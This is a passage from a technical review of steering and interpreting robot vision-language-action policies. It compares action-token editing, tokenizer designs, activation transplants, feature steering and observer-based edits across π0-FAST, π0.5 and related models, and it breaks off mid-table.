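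### Does the policy still adapt after an insertion?

The inserted tokens are ones the policy might never have chosen, so they could push it into a fixed response that ignores the scene. To check, Chan and Kao scattered blocks in 20 arrangements, inserted two tokens for each of four directions, and measured the entropy of every later token:

$$H_i=-\sum_{z}p(z\mid z_{<i},o)\,\log p(z\mid z_{<i},o).$$

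Entropy is low when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one token. It was fairly low for the first token after the insertion, rose for the second, and fell again later in the chunk. The completions differed between scenes.

This rules out a complete collapse, in which the same prefix always produces the same chunk. It doesn't show that the differences were useful, for example that they turned the gripper to match a block's orientation. The insertion could also have reduced variety without eliminating it, and a comparison with the entropy of unsteered chunks would help check for that.

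### Correcting the robot's choices

Editing the tokens can also correct the robot's actions when the policy misunderstands an instruction. *FAST* reports that π0-FAST follows instructions more closely than the diffusion version of π0 on DROID tasks, where the diffusion model often ignored them. But when Chan and Kao set out two cubes and two longer blocks in blue and green, π0-FAST picked up the wrong object every time they asked for the green cube or the long blue block. Inserting tokens that steered the robot toward the correct object raised success to 100% for both instructions and required changing fewer than a quarter of the tokens in each trajectory. The person supplied the correct target, so the policy's understanding of the instruction didn't improve.

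Seven users then steered the robot with a keyboard in two household tasks, inserting four tokens per key press. In the first task, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close the drawer. The success rate rose from 10.0% without steering to 72.5% with it, and the median time for successful trials fell from 74.0 to 42.0 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant. The unsteered policy often failed to find the drawer or jammed it by pushing at a bad angle.

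The second task was to swap two sponges between plates, using a third plate as temporary storage. Steering raised the average score from 16.7% to 93.8%, where each of the three required moves earned a third of the credit. The unsteered policy never completed the swap. The policy has no memory of earlier steps, so the users kept track of which sponges it had already moved.

The study doesn't include a condition where the same users move the arm with the same keys but without the policy. Chan and Kao expect that direct control would close the drawer harshly, whereas the policy slowed down near the end. That is plausible, but without the comparison we can't tell how much of the 72.5% is due to the policy.

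### Could a continuous policy do the same?

Chan and Kao tested only π0-FAST, so their results show that token editing works, but not whether it works better than editing continuous actions. Part of the edit carries over to continuous actions, because changing a chunk's first cosine coefficient is the same as adding a constant velocity to every step, and an engineer can do that to the output of a regression or flow policy. The cosine transform is also reversible and doesn't need tokens.

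The methods differ in how the rest of the movement responds to an edit. In π0-FAST, the later tokens depend on the inserted ones, so the policy can add a grasp that suits the new direction. A regression head has already finished its chunk, so it can respond only after the next camera image. A flow or diffusion policy is in between because it can hold part of a chunk fixed while it refines the rest. A fair test would give users the same keys with π0 and π0-FAST, and include a simple baseline where the program just adds the velocity.

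Speed might favor the continuous policy. On the same consumer graphics card, π0-FAST takes about 750 milliseconds to produce a one-second chunk and the diffusion version takes about 100. A key press can affect only a chunk that the policy hasn't generated yet, so slower generation makes the robot respond later.

### What compression costs the interpreter

A reader can tell from a binned token's position in the sequence which joint it moves and when. A FAST token affects every moment in the chunk and may cover several coordinates. Its meaning also depends on how many coefficients the earlier tokens covered.

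The same movement can be split into tokens in several ways. The row in the example could be (9, 4), (−5) and five zeros, or (9), (4, −5) and five zeros, if the vocabulary contains those tokens. Shirai, Motoda and colleagues (2026) point out in *TOAST* that byte-pair encoding chooses the split from frequency statistics, so token boundaries need not match anything physical. Anyone comparing two chunks or looking for a dangerous one has to decode them first.

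Shirai and colleagues trained policies on randomly chosen spellings of each movement. This made little difference with all the LIBERO data (91.4% success, against 90.9% with fixed spellings), but with a sixteenth of the data it raised success from 36.0% to 42.8%. Such training might also make a policy more tolerant of tokens that a person inserts, though they didn't test this.

Their tokenizer also lists all the frequencies of one coordinate before starting on the next. Policies can evidently learn this order, but it would work badly for Chan and Kao's method, because the first two tokens might describe one joint in detail without specifying the arm's direction.

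Variable token length creates a more serious problem, because the decoder needs an exact number of coefficients. Suppose an editor replaces the token (9, 4) in the example with a token for (9, 4, 0). The row now has nine numbers instead of eight, and the −5 moves from the sideways coordinate to the forward one. If the decoder drops the surplus zero at the end, the sideways movement becomes constant and the forward movement speeds up.

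Policies make such errors even when no one edits their tokens. In *ReAT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy with FAST tokens on 90 demonstrations of bucket stacking and had it generate 300 chunks. Depending on the sampling method, 251 to 263 of them had the wrong number of coefficients. All 300 chunks that were encoded from the demonstrations decoded correctly, so the errors came from the policy's predictions. The policy failed to stack the buckets in all 20 attempts on a real arm.

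The failure rate depends heavily on the policy and the decoder. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ActionCodec2* that the official FAST decoder discards a chunk with even one coefficient too many or too few and keeps the robot still. They added zeros to short rows and cut long ones. With this repair and the much larger G0.5 policy, FAST reached 92.8% on LIBERO. But the repair changes the movement without notice, and an operator who inserts tokens would want to know when this happens.

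### Tokenizers designed to be ordered or always decodable

Several newer tokenizers keep some of FAST's advantages but avoid its undecodable sequences. *OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that action tokens should have: few tokens per chunk, a valid movement for every possible sequence, and an order that puts the important information first. Binned tokens lack the first and third, and FAST lacks the second.

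OAT learns an encoder and decoder that represent a chunk of 32 action steps with eight tokens. Training hides a random number of the last tokens, and the decoder must reconstruct the whole chunk from the rest. This forces the encoder to put the coarse movement into the first tokens. On LIBERO, a small policy succeeded 11.7% of the time when it executed the movement decoded from one token, 39.8% with two, 46.4% with four and 56.3% with all eight. Without hiding tokens in training, the success rate with all eight was only 35.2%, so the order itself helped the policy learn.

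ReAT builds on the same idea by defining each token as a correction. The encoder compares the demonstrated chunk with the draft decoded so far and produces a token for the remaining error. Zhan and colleagues measured a 71.2% success rate for ReAT with eight tokens on LIBERO's multistep tasks, compared with 61.5% for OAT. However, the tokens are hard to interpret because the same token can produce different corrections on different drafts. If someone replaced the first token, every later correction would apply to a draft it wasn't meant for, unless the policy regenerated the later tokens.

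ActionCodec2 goes back to tokens for particular moments. It divides each coordinate's possible movement in one step into a small set of fixed movements. For example, 17 movements spaced 10 mm apart cover an axis along which the arm can move up to 80 mm either way. A variant of byte-pair encoding then merges movements that often occur together, across any coordinates and nearby steps. Every token fills a known set of coordinates and times, so a mask can exclude tokens that don't fit the remaining gaps. Dong and colleagues saw no undecodable sequence in 12,510 episodes.

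| Tokens | What one token sets | Does every sequence decode? | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| binned | one coordinate at one step | yes, at the right length | the first step |
| FAST | one or more frequency coefficients | no | the overall movement |
| OAT | part of a learned code for the chunk | yes | the coarse movement |
| ReAT | a correction that depends on the draft | yes | a first draft of the chunk |
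| ActionCodec2 | fixed movements at known steps | yes, with the mask | the first step |

ActionCodec2's tokens are easier to read than FAST's, but a single token still can't be taken literally. The encoder chooses each movement to correct the rounding error left by earlier ones. If the arm moves 3.4 mm in each of three steps, the encoded movements are 0, 10 and 0 mm. The position stays within 5 mm of the true path, but a reader who looked only at the first token would think the arm had stopped.

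### Do the new tokens make policies steerable?

The OAT and ReAT experiments vary how many tokens the policy generates, but nobody chooses a token to redirect the robot, so it is unknown whether OAT's first token would steer the robot as well as the first two FAST tokens did. A coarse learned code might mix direction with speed or grip, and a user would have no formula to find the token that means "left". With ReAT and OAT, the user could at least encode a chunk that moves left and insert its first token, as Chan and Kao did.

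Some policies use action tokens only in training, so there are no tokens to edit when the robot runs. *X-Tokenizer* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the first level of its code to capture coarse intent, such as moving to a cup, and the deeper levels to add precision. But the tokens serve only as training targets for the vision-language backbone. In operation, the token branch is switched off and a flow-matching expert produces the movement. Some of the policies in *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) use OAT tokens in the same way.

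ActionCodec2 comes closest to a steering test. It turns tokens into movements step by step, so the policy can receive new measurements in the middle of a chunk. This feedback raised success from 64.7% to 79.0% when Dong and colleagues randomized object weight and the friction in the arm's joints. It also raised the rate of grasping moving objects from 27.6% to 46.2%. An operator could enter corrections at the same points, but the researchers fed in only measured states and positions.

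General-purpose AI models also wrote the tokens directly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find the right order of three blocks by trial and error in simulation. It could save useful token sequences as named routines, and over four rounds it went from 17.0 decisions per attempted answer to 8.3. When it had to specify target positions instead of tokens, it needed about 45. In a new rearrangement task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 16 decisions with 13 saved routines and failed after 63 without them, though each condition had only one episode.

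These tests show that a model outside the policy can use the tokens as a control language. Because that model chose every movement and no robot policy completed the chunk, the tests don't show that the tokens make a trained policy easier to steer. Testing this would require repeating Chan and Kao's block experiment with policies that share a backbone and differ only in their tokenizer.

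## Transplanting activations from one task to another

Activation injection extends activation patching to a whole episode. It requires only access to a policy's layers, so unlike token editing, it also works on policies that don't output tokens, such as regression and flow-matching policies. Grant and colleagues used it to test whether activations recorded during one task would make a policy perform that task when it was supposed to be doing another.

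### How the transplant works

The researchers first run task A, the source, and save the residual stream at chosen layers for every time step $t$. They then start task B, the destination, and overwrite the same layers $\ell$:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)}\leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)} .$$

In π0.5, they overwrite the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. They overwrite only the 50 action positions when instructions of different lengths produce sequences of different lengths. If the recording ends before the episode does, the policy continues unmodified.

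To score a run, they compare its actions with those from normal runs of both tasks:

$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t^{\text{inj}},a_t^{A})-\cos(a_t^{\text{inj}},a_t^{B}).$$

A positive value means that the injected run is closer to task A. The override rate leaves out near-ties:

$$\text{override rate}=\Pr\big(\Delta_t>\tau\;\big|\;|\Delta_t|>\tau\big),\qquad \tau=0.05 .$$

For example, cosines of 0.60 with A and 0.50 with B count as an override, while cosines of 0.60 and 0.57 are excluded. The rate measures how often A is closer among cases where one task is clearly closer, but not how common those cases are. An override doesn't require a close match, since cosines of 0.10 and 0.00 also count.

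### Override rates in five policies

| Policy | Output type | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | flow matching | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | flow matching | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | regression | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | diffusion / flow matching | 57.0% | not reported | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | flow matching | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

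Injection nearly always stopped the policies from completing task B, but they varied widely in how much they took up task A. X-VLA's 99.8% covers only the 40.0% of its results that Grant and colleagues did not class as ties. Ties made up 20.9% of results for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.3% for π0.5. A sixth model, ACT, is uninformative here because the injection did not change its output.

The metric matters as much as the ties. Comparing the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded actions gives rates, with ties included, of 52.8% for X-VLA and 6.7% for GR00T. For OpenVLA-OFT, one of the paper's tables lists action cosine as the metric, but the text mentions gripper velocity. Small differences between policies in the table therefore mean little.

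Some of the averages also combine quite different results. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the mean of 78.6% for injections into its action expert and 25.6% for injections into its vision-language model. GR00T's rate was 85.6% on the Goal suite, 52.2% on Object and 33.3% on the multistep tasks.

For π0.5, comparing whole paths mostly supports the high score. Dynamic time warping lines up two paths that unfold at different speeds and measures the remaining distance between them. By this measure, the injected path was closer to task A's in 90.7% of Goal episodes and 86.4% of Spatial ones, but in only 45.8% of the 24 multistep episodes. Grant and colleagues attribute the multistep result to injected episodes that end early.

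However, the override rate can be high even when the robot doesn't perform task A. Shuffling the order of the recorded steps lowered π0.5's override rate only from 100% to 87.0%. A robot can hardly complete a task with its steps in random order, so the metric must partly reflect the average direction of movement.

### Full injection as playback

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn motor programs tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace, but the π0.5 result has a simpler explanation. The researchers overwrite the expert's last layer, which is followed only by a fixed readout, so the current images and instruction can't affect the output during the injection. The robot receives task A's recorded commands plus some noise. Replaying those commands directly to the motors would also produce a high override rate.

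The earlier control, which used random vectors of equal length, gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes, close to the 50% expected by chance. This shows that the recorded content matters and that a large disturbance alone doesn't produce task A. It doesn't rule out that the transplanted activations act only as a recording, because a recording would pass the same test.

The researchers also fine-tuned π0.5 on 168 demonstrations instead of 1,693. With either amount of data, injection overrode task B in all 54 episodes. They take this as evidence that the programs don't result from the amount of training data. Playback would produce the same result in any policy that can do task A.

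Partial injection is more informative, because the current scene still affects the output. In a dose-response test, Grant and colleagues mixed the live and recorded activations in the same two layers of π0.5:

$$h'=(1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{live}}+\alpha\,h_{\text{source}} .$$

Each row below covers 35 episodes, five for each of seven task pairs.

| $\alpha$ | Episodes closer to task A | Success at task B | Mean cosine with A | Mean cosine with B |
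|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 97.1% | 0.360 | 0.904 |
| 0.25 | 11.4% | 54.3% | 0.475 | 0.782 |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 8.6% | 0.705 | 0.312 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 14.3% | 0.604 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 100% | 11.4% | 0.551 | 0.147 |

At half strength ($\alpha = 0.5$), the robot's movement was closer to task A than to task B in nearly every episode. If a stored program switched on only at full strength, the robot would have kept doing task B until $\alpha$ reached 1. Grant and colleagues conclude that the injection gradually biases the movement.

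Averaging two movements could produce this pattern. The researchers mix the activations in two successive layers, so the recording's share of the final activation is roughly $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ if the last layer is approximately linear. That share is 44% at $\alpha=0.25$ and 75% at $\alpha=0.5$. It exceeds half somewhere between those two settings, which is also where most episodes change from B to A.

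At $\alpha=0.25$, success at task B fell by 43 percentage points, while only 4 of 35 episodes moved closer to A. This is discouraging for an operator, because an injection too weak to redirect the robot can still disrupt what it was doing.

### The leftover noise in flow matching

Injection into a flow-matching head has a complication that comes from the output type itself. The head starts with random noise $\epsilon$ and adds $N$ velocity steps. In the source run, the result is

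$$a_A=\epsilon_A+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}v_n^A .$$

Overwriting the last layer at every refinement step fixes the velocities at $v_n^A$, but the destination run starts from different noise, $\epsilon_B$. Its output is

$$\hat a=\epsilon_B+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}v_n^A=a_A+(\epsilon_B-\epsilon_A).$$

Suppose that for one coordinate the source noise was 0.5 and the source action was 0.3, so the velocity steps added up to −0.2. If the new noise is −0.9, the injected run outputs −1.1 instead of 0.3. Normally the velocity depends on the current draft, so the head would move a draft that started at −0.9 toward a sensible action, but the transplant removes that correction.

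Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. When they reused the source noise, the output matched the source action exactly. Two fresh noise samples gave errors of 2.18 and 3.73, both larger than the action's norm of 1.03. The formula predicts errors of this size, since for an action with seven coordinates, the difference between two independent standard normal samples has a root-mean-square length of $\sqrt{14}\approx3.7$.

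The researchers didn't reuse the source noise in the simulated override tests above, so this error affects the results for the flow-matching policies but not for OpenVLA-OFT. A flow-matching policy can still show a high override rate because the metric compares directions over a whole episode, where random offsets tend to cancel out. The error might also explain why the mean cosine with task A fell from 0.705 at half strength to 0.551 at full strength, since the live activations can still correct some of the noise at half strength.

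Regression has no such term, because the same final activations always give the same numbers. In a token head, the final activations determine every token's score, so the same activations give the same top choice. A policy that samples its tokens may pick a different one, but it still picks from the options that the source activations made likely, and it doesn't add the old and new random draws together.

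Even a discrete flow head like the one Yi and colleagues trained should avoid the problem, because none of its random starting tokens remain in the output.

When transplanting activations in a continuous flow policy, an experimenter should save the noise with the activations and reuse both. An experimenter who saves only the activations could wrongly conclude that the policy resists injection.

### Trials on a physical arm

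Grant and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on a UR10e arm with 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. The policy succeeded in 76.2% of 210 normal trials. They tested injection on two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one. They reused the source noise this time because fresh noise had weakened the override and made the gripper commands too large.

The table shows how often the robot performed the task from the recording.

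| Condition | Block recording, toy instruction | Toy recording, block instruction |
|---|---|---|
| injection | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| no injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| random vectors of the same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight injected trials that didn't count as the toy task, the arm also reached for the toy first and did something else only after failing to grasp it. So the transplant works on hardware, at least for this policy and pair of tasks.

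The researchers moved the source object 10 to 15 cm to test whether the injected movement follows the object or its old coordinates. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on air. When they swapped the two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Playback would also produce these results, since the recorded activations contain no information about where the object is now. Without the injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new position, which is evidence against the idea that the policy's own movements are tied to fixed coordinates, at least for these objects and distances.

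Tests without injection better support Grant and colleagues' view. They cite LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects from their usual positions, where π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%, and π0's and OpenVLA's fell to 0% on all four suites. π0 uses flow matching and OpenVLA uses binned tokens, so neither output type protects against the problem.

They also found that π0.5 failed on all 25 starting layouts in one group for a stove task, though it succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 trials on two neighboring groups. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed on all 25, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 23. A single group of layouts is too little evidence to attribute OpenVLA-OFT's success to its regression head.

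### Restoring a goal without an instruction

Full injection gives an operator little more than replaying recorded commands would. A more useful edit would set the goal and leave the policy to compute the movement from the current images. Grant and colleagues tested for such an edit by replacing the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and editing activations in the vision-language model rather than the action expert.

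They ran the policy with the true instruction and with the filler, then took the average difference in activations at each instruction position $p$, which they call the gap, $g_p$. One version of the edit adds each gap at its own position. A simpler version averages the gaps into one direction and adds that direction at every position, scaled to the length of the activation there:

$$u=\frac{\sum_p g_p}{\big\|\sum_p g_p\big\|},\qquad h_p'=h_p+\rho\,\|h_p\|\,u .$$

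Here $\rho$ sets the strength. The results are numbers of episodes in which the robot completed the chosen task.

| Policy | Filler only | True instruction | Separate gaps | Single direction | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12/150 | 139/150 | not reported | 113/150 | 6/150 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3/100 | 91/100 | 93/100 | not reported | 10/100 |
| X-VLA | 2/90 | 86/90 | 50/90 | not reported | 3/90 |
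| SmolVLA | 0/50 | 46/50 | 26/50 | 0/150 | 0/150 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6/30 | 30/30 | 8/30 | not reported | 6/30 |

In π0.5, adding a single direction at one early layer restored the goal in 75% of episodes and worked for nine of the ten tasks. Adding the direction for a different task led to the chosen task in only 2 of 150 episodes, so the effect depends on the goal the direction represents. The method worked at layers 2 and 5 after an initial attempt at layers 9 and 13 failed, which suggests that π0.5 uses the instruction in its early layers.

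SmolVLA needs a separate edit at each position. If the gaps point in different directions, averaging them can cancel the information. GR00T performed as well when the gaps were applied separately as it did with the true instruction.

Under these edits, the details of the movement still depend on the current images, so playback can't explain the edits' effects. The evidence for steering is still limited, because the researchers computed each edit from runs of the same task in the same scene. They restored a goal the policy could already reach, and didn't test whether the edit could override an instruction to do something else.

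A related test in π0.5's action expert shows why the location matters. The researchers identified the 20 of its 1,024 activation coordinates that best distinguished four goals, then replaced only those coordinates' values with values from another task. On three of five task pairs, the robot still completed its original task every time, and on a fourth it did so 67% of the time. The coordinates contained information about the goal, but changing them didn't redirect the robot.

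Factors other than its regression head could explain why OpenVLA-OFT didn't respond. The edit enters many layers before the head. OpenVLA-OFT also has no separate vision-language model, so a single language model with bidirectional attention processes the images and the instruction and prepares the action. Grant and colleagues report results for only two layers of this policy, with three episodes per task, so editing another layer might work. Testing OpenVLA, which they didn't do, would show whether a token policy with a similar backbone responds.

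### What two action experts do with changed instructions

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined how the instruction affects the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They changed instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects absent from the scene, and deleting the instruction.

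For each changed instruction, they restored the original activations at one layer and measured the effect on the flow-matching loss, $\mathcal M$:

$$\text{effect}(\ell)=\mathcal M(\text{original activation restored at }\ell)-\mathcal M(\text{changed instruction}).$$

A negative value means that restoring the layer brought the predicted velocity closer to the demonstrated one. The data were 10,000 time steps sampled from recordings of LIBERO's multistep tasks.

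Both policies responded strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but only weakly to synonyms or absent objects. In GR00T, naming a random object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. If the original instruction said "mug", a policy that used the noun to find its target should respond very differently to "cup" and "trombone".

The instruction mattered at different layers in the two policies. In GR00T, the effects rose and fell in a regular pattern across the early layers, matching the layers where the action network attends to the vision-language model's output. In π0.5, which shares attention between the two networks throughout, the effects were concentrated in the earliest layers and some later ones. π0.5 was more sensitive to changed verbs, and GR00T to changed nouns. Both use flow matching, so these differences must come from something else, such as how each model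 takes in language or its training.

The study also tested a popular shortcut. Restoring each layer in turn requires many runs, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient:

$$\text{effect}(\ell)\approx(a_\ell^{\text{original}}-a_\ell^{\text{changed}})^{\top}\,\nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{changed}}}\mathcal M .$$

The shortcut's estimates correlated with the actual effects at 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. With the direction reversed, the shortcut predicted almost no effect at four of π0.5's layers where the actual effect was strongly negative. Much of the layer-by-layer analysis of π0.5 is uncertain because it relies on these estimates.

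Wulff and Cangelosi ran no rollouts and compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If they changed "left" to "right" and the policy correctly went right, its loss would rise. Their results therefore show that language affects the action, but not that the policy understands the language.

Wulff and Cangelosi consider their findings consistent with Grant and colleagues' early conclusion that π0.5 mostly ignores instructions, but Grant and colleagues have since changed that conclusion. In June 2026, they still reported that π0.5 completed 80.0% of Goal episodes with an empty instruction. Their current figure, from 500 episodes, is 5.8%, which better fits the strong response to a missing instruction that Wulff and Cangelosi measured.

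### Separating the head from the action expert

π0.5, X-VLA and SmolVLA all use flow matching, but their override rates with ties included are 99.6%, 39.5% and 52.1%. They also differ when the instruction is empty. On the Object suite, π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time, X-VLA 60.0% and SmolVLA 0.0%. Knowing that a policy uses flow matching therefore tells an operator little about how it will respond to a transplant or a missing instruction.

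Some of the variation comes from differences in method. In π0.5, the researchers overwrote the entire input to the final readout. In SmolVLA, they could overwrite only one sublayer's contribution, so the policy's own earlier activations still reached the output. SmolVLA's lower rate may be due more to this weaker intervention than to the policy being harder to redirect.

A separate action expert gives researchers two places to intervene. Injecting activations into the expert usually made the robot reach for the wrong place, while injecting them into the vision-language model made it stall. Grant and colleagues suggest using this difference to diagnose faults. A confident movement to the wrong place suggests a fault in the expert, and a failure to commit to any movement suggests one in the vision-language model. They measured the difference in override rates only in SmolVLA, and they haven't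 shown that the rule identifies faults that arise on their own.

This advantage doesn't depend on flow matching, since a regression head can also use a separate expert. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned π0 models with flow and with regression, and these would make a good comparison because they share an architecture. Researchers could apply the same goal edit to both, then the same full injection with saved noise. If the goal edit works equally well in both, the way π0 separates language from movement is a better explanation than flow matching. A comparison with action tokens would have to start with OpenVLA or π0-FAST, because none of the six models in the injection study outputs them.

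## Steering along learned directions inside the network

Unlike a transplant, adding a single vector to an activation keeps what the policy has just computed about the scene, so the robot can still respond to where the objects are. The hard part is finding a vector that changes one chosen aspect of the movement. Researchers have found candidates using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), linear probes, and comparisons of successful and failed rollouts. A method from November 2026 learns them by trying vectors and measuring how the policy's output changes.

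### General and memorized features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA and sorted the features into general and memorized ones before steering with any of them. A general feature activates at the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many episodes, while a memorized feature is specific to one episode or scene and tends to stay active for much of it.

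The researchers labeled 30 features by hand for each dataset and fitted a classifier to four measurements: how many times a feature switches on per episode ($s$), the share of episodes in which it appears ($c$), its average peak ($p$), and the share of an episode that each activation lasts ($r$). For LIBERO, the classifier was

$$P(\text{general})=\sigma(-4.20+1.89\,s+1.80\,c+0.52\,p-0.36\,r),$$

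where $\sigma$ converts the sum to a probability. A feature that switches on twice per episode, appears in 99% of episodes, peaks at 0.5 and lasts a tenth of the episode each time scores 0.83. With the same peak, a feature that switches on once, appears in 2% of episodes and lasts 80% of the episode scores 0.09.

| Policy and data | Episodes analyzed | Features classed as general |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO | 1,693 | 188 of 7,175 (2.6%) |
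| π0.5 backbone, DROID | 2,000 | 719 of 6,649 (10.8%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 428 | 42 of 9,389 (0.4%) |

General features were more common with the DROID sample, which covers 1,545 tasks, than with the less diverse LIBERO data, which covers 40. The exact shares are less reliable because each dataset has its own classifier, and a feature with a general meaning can be classified as memorized if its object is rare. OpenVLA's low share of general features doesn't show that action tokens cause memorization, because its data covered only ten tasks.

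Knowledge insulation is a training method that protects the vision-language backbone from damage while the action expert learns to control the robot. Its apparent effect was small. In one backbone layer on DROID, the median classifier score for a model trained without insulation fell from 0.190 after 10,000 steps to 0.181 after 90,000, while a model with insulation scored 0.206. Both π0.5 models in the table had insulation, so insulation doesn't explain the difference between LIBERO and DROID.

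Swann and colleagues then added general features to layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, testing two features on three LIBERO tasks each. One is normally active when the gripper is lined up above an object. Adding it made the robot approach the object and hover there. The other is active while the robot carries something, and adding it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Both effects matched the features' labels, but the robot no longer did its task.

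The paper presents these results as trajectories and videos instead of success rates, and includes no hardware trials. Steering with many other features that had clear labels produced weak or unpredictable effects.

### The smallest edit that reaches a target

Adding a fixed vector takes no account of what the robot is already doing. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid this by reading the feature first and editing only if it is out of range. They train a linear probe, which they call an observer, to estimate a feature such as the height of a lift from the activation $x$:

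$$\hat\xi=w^\top x+b .$$

Suppose the estimate is below the lowest acceptable value, $m$. The edit $u$ must close the gap, so $w^\top u=m-\hat\xi$. Many vectors satisfy this equation. But $w^\top u$ can't exceed $\|w\|\,\|u\|$, so $u$ must have a length of at least $(m-\hat\xi)/\|w\|$. Only a vector pointing along $w$ can be that short:

$$u=(m-\hat\xi)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}.$$

If the estimate is too high, the upper limit takes the place of $m$. If it is already in range, $u=0$.

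For example, let $w=(0.03,\,0.04)$, $b=0$ and $x=(2,\,1)$. The observer predicts a lift of $0.06+0.04=0.10$ meters, and the operator wants at least 0.20. Since $\|w\|^2=0.0025$, the edit is

$$u=0.10\times\frac{(0.03,\,0.04)}{0.0025}=(1.2,\,1.6).$$

The new activation is $(3.2,\,2.6)$ and the new prediction is $0.096+0.104=0.20$. This edit has length 2, whereas reaching the same prediction by changing only the first coordinate would take an edit of length 3.3. In a real policy, $x$ is the average over all token positions. Buurmeijer and colleagues add $u$ at every position, which is the smallest total change that shifts the average by $u$.

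The formula guarantees the observer's prediction but not the robot's behavior. *ObserverBench* (2026) points out that an observer can estimate a quantity correctly and still give the controller an unhelpful direction.

Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore tested the edit in rollouts with π0.5. The table shows how often the robot behaved as they wanted. Clamping neurons is their version of Häon and colleagues' method.

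| Desired behavior | Rollouts | Unsteered | Prompt | Clamped neurons | Observer edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a bottle at its base (simulation) | 100 | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a coffee mug by its handle (real arm) | 50 | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana over a fork for a blender (real arm) | 50 | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven (real arm) | 50 | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

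These named changes had a clear benefit and little downside. The robot picked up an object in every hardware trial, and the edit added about 1% to computing time. However, the researchers didn't test whether the robot could finish the blender and oven tasks, and 50 correct choices out of 50 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

In another test, with 100 LIBERO rollouts per method, the robot had to keep its lift either below 10 cm or above 20 cm while carrying an object. The observer edit made the robot comply much more often and kept task success high. Clipping the commanded motion also worked well, so an operator may not need an internal edit for a limit that is easy to state in coordinates, though a preference for grasping a mug by its handle is harder to state that way.

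### The same edit in π0 and π0-FAST

Buurmeijer and colleagues also compared two output types more directly than most studies do. They added $\alpha w$ to one backbone layer at a time in π0, which outputs actions by flow matching, and in π0-FAST, which outputs them as tokens. Across 50 LIBERO episodes, stronger edits generally produced larger changes in all six movement coordinates in both policies, but the gripper's response was less regular.

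Linear probes could also read the gripper's position from the backbones of both kinds of policy, explaining at least 81% of the variance in every case. How well they could read the upcoming action differed more between simulated and real data than between architectures. These results are evidence that action tokens do not make a policy's internals unusually hard to read or edit.

However, the smooth response is an average. Suppose an edit makes π0-FAST choose a different token in one of ten situations, and this moves the arm by 1 cm. The average change is 1 mm, the same as for a flow policy that moves the arm 1 mm farther every time. An operator would notice the difference, because the token policy's movement would stay the same in nine situations and change by 1 cm in the other.

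### Keeping the directions that go with success

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied one method to both output types and measured task success. COAST is designed to make the robot succeed more often at its assigned task, so it doesn't let an operator choose a different behavior.

The method starts with 15 rollouts of a task and separates the activations from successes and failures. For each group it builds a conceptor, a matrix that preserves the directions along which the activations vary most. If $R$ is the group's covariance matrix and $a$ is a setting called the aperture, then

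$$C=R\,(R+a^{-2}I)^{-1}.$$

A direction with variance $\lambda$ has its activation multiplied by $\lambda/(\lambda+a^{-2})$, which is close to 1 for large variances and close to 0 for small ones. COAST then combines the two conceptors to keep what is prominent in successes but not in failures, and blends the result with the identity matrix:

$$C_{\text{steer}}=\big(C_{\text{success}}^{-1}+(I-C_{\text{failure}})^{-1}-I\big)^{-1},\qquad h'=\big[(1-\beta)I+\beta\,C_{\text{steer}}\big]h .$$

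If both conceptors scale a direction independently of the others, with a factor of 0.9 in successes and 0.2 in failures, the combined factor is $1/(1/0.9+1/0.8-1)=0.73$. If the factor is 0.9 in both, the combined factor is 0.10. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the direction keeps 97% of its activation in the first case and 91% in the second.

COAST shrinks the activation along every direction, but less along those associated with success. Later layers normalize their inputs, so the effect is probably similar to amplifying the success directions.

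The table shows average success with the same gate at every generation step. MetaWorld is a simulated benchmark of short tabletop tasks, and Diffusion Policy is a robot policy that isn't built on a vision-language model.

| Benchmark | Policy | Output type | Tasks | Unsteered | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
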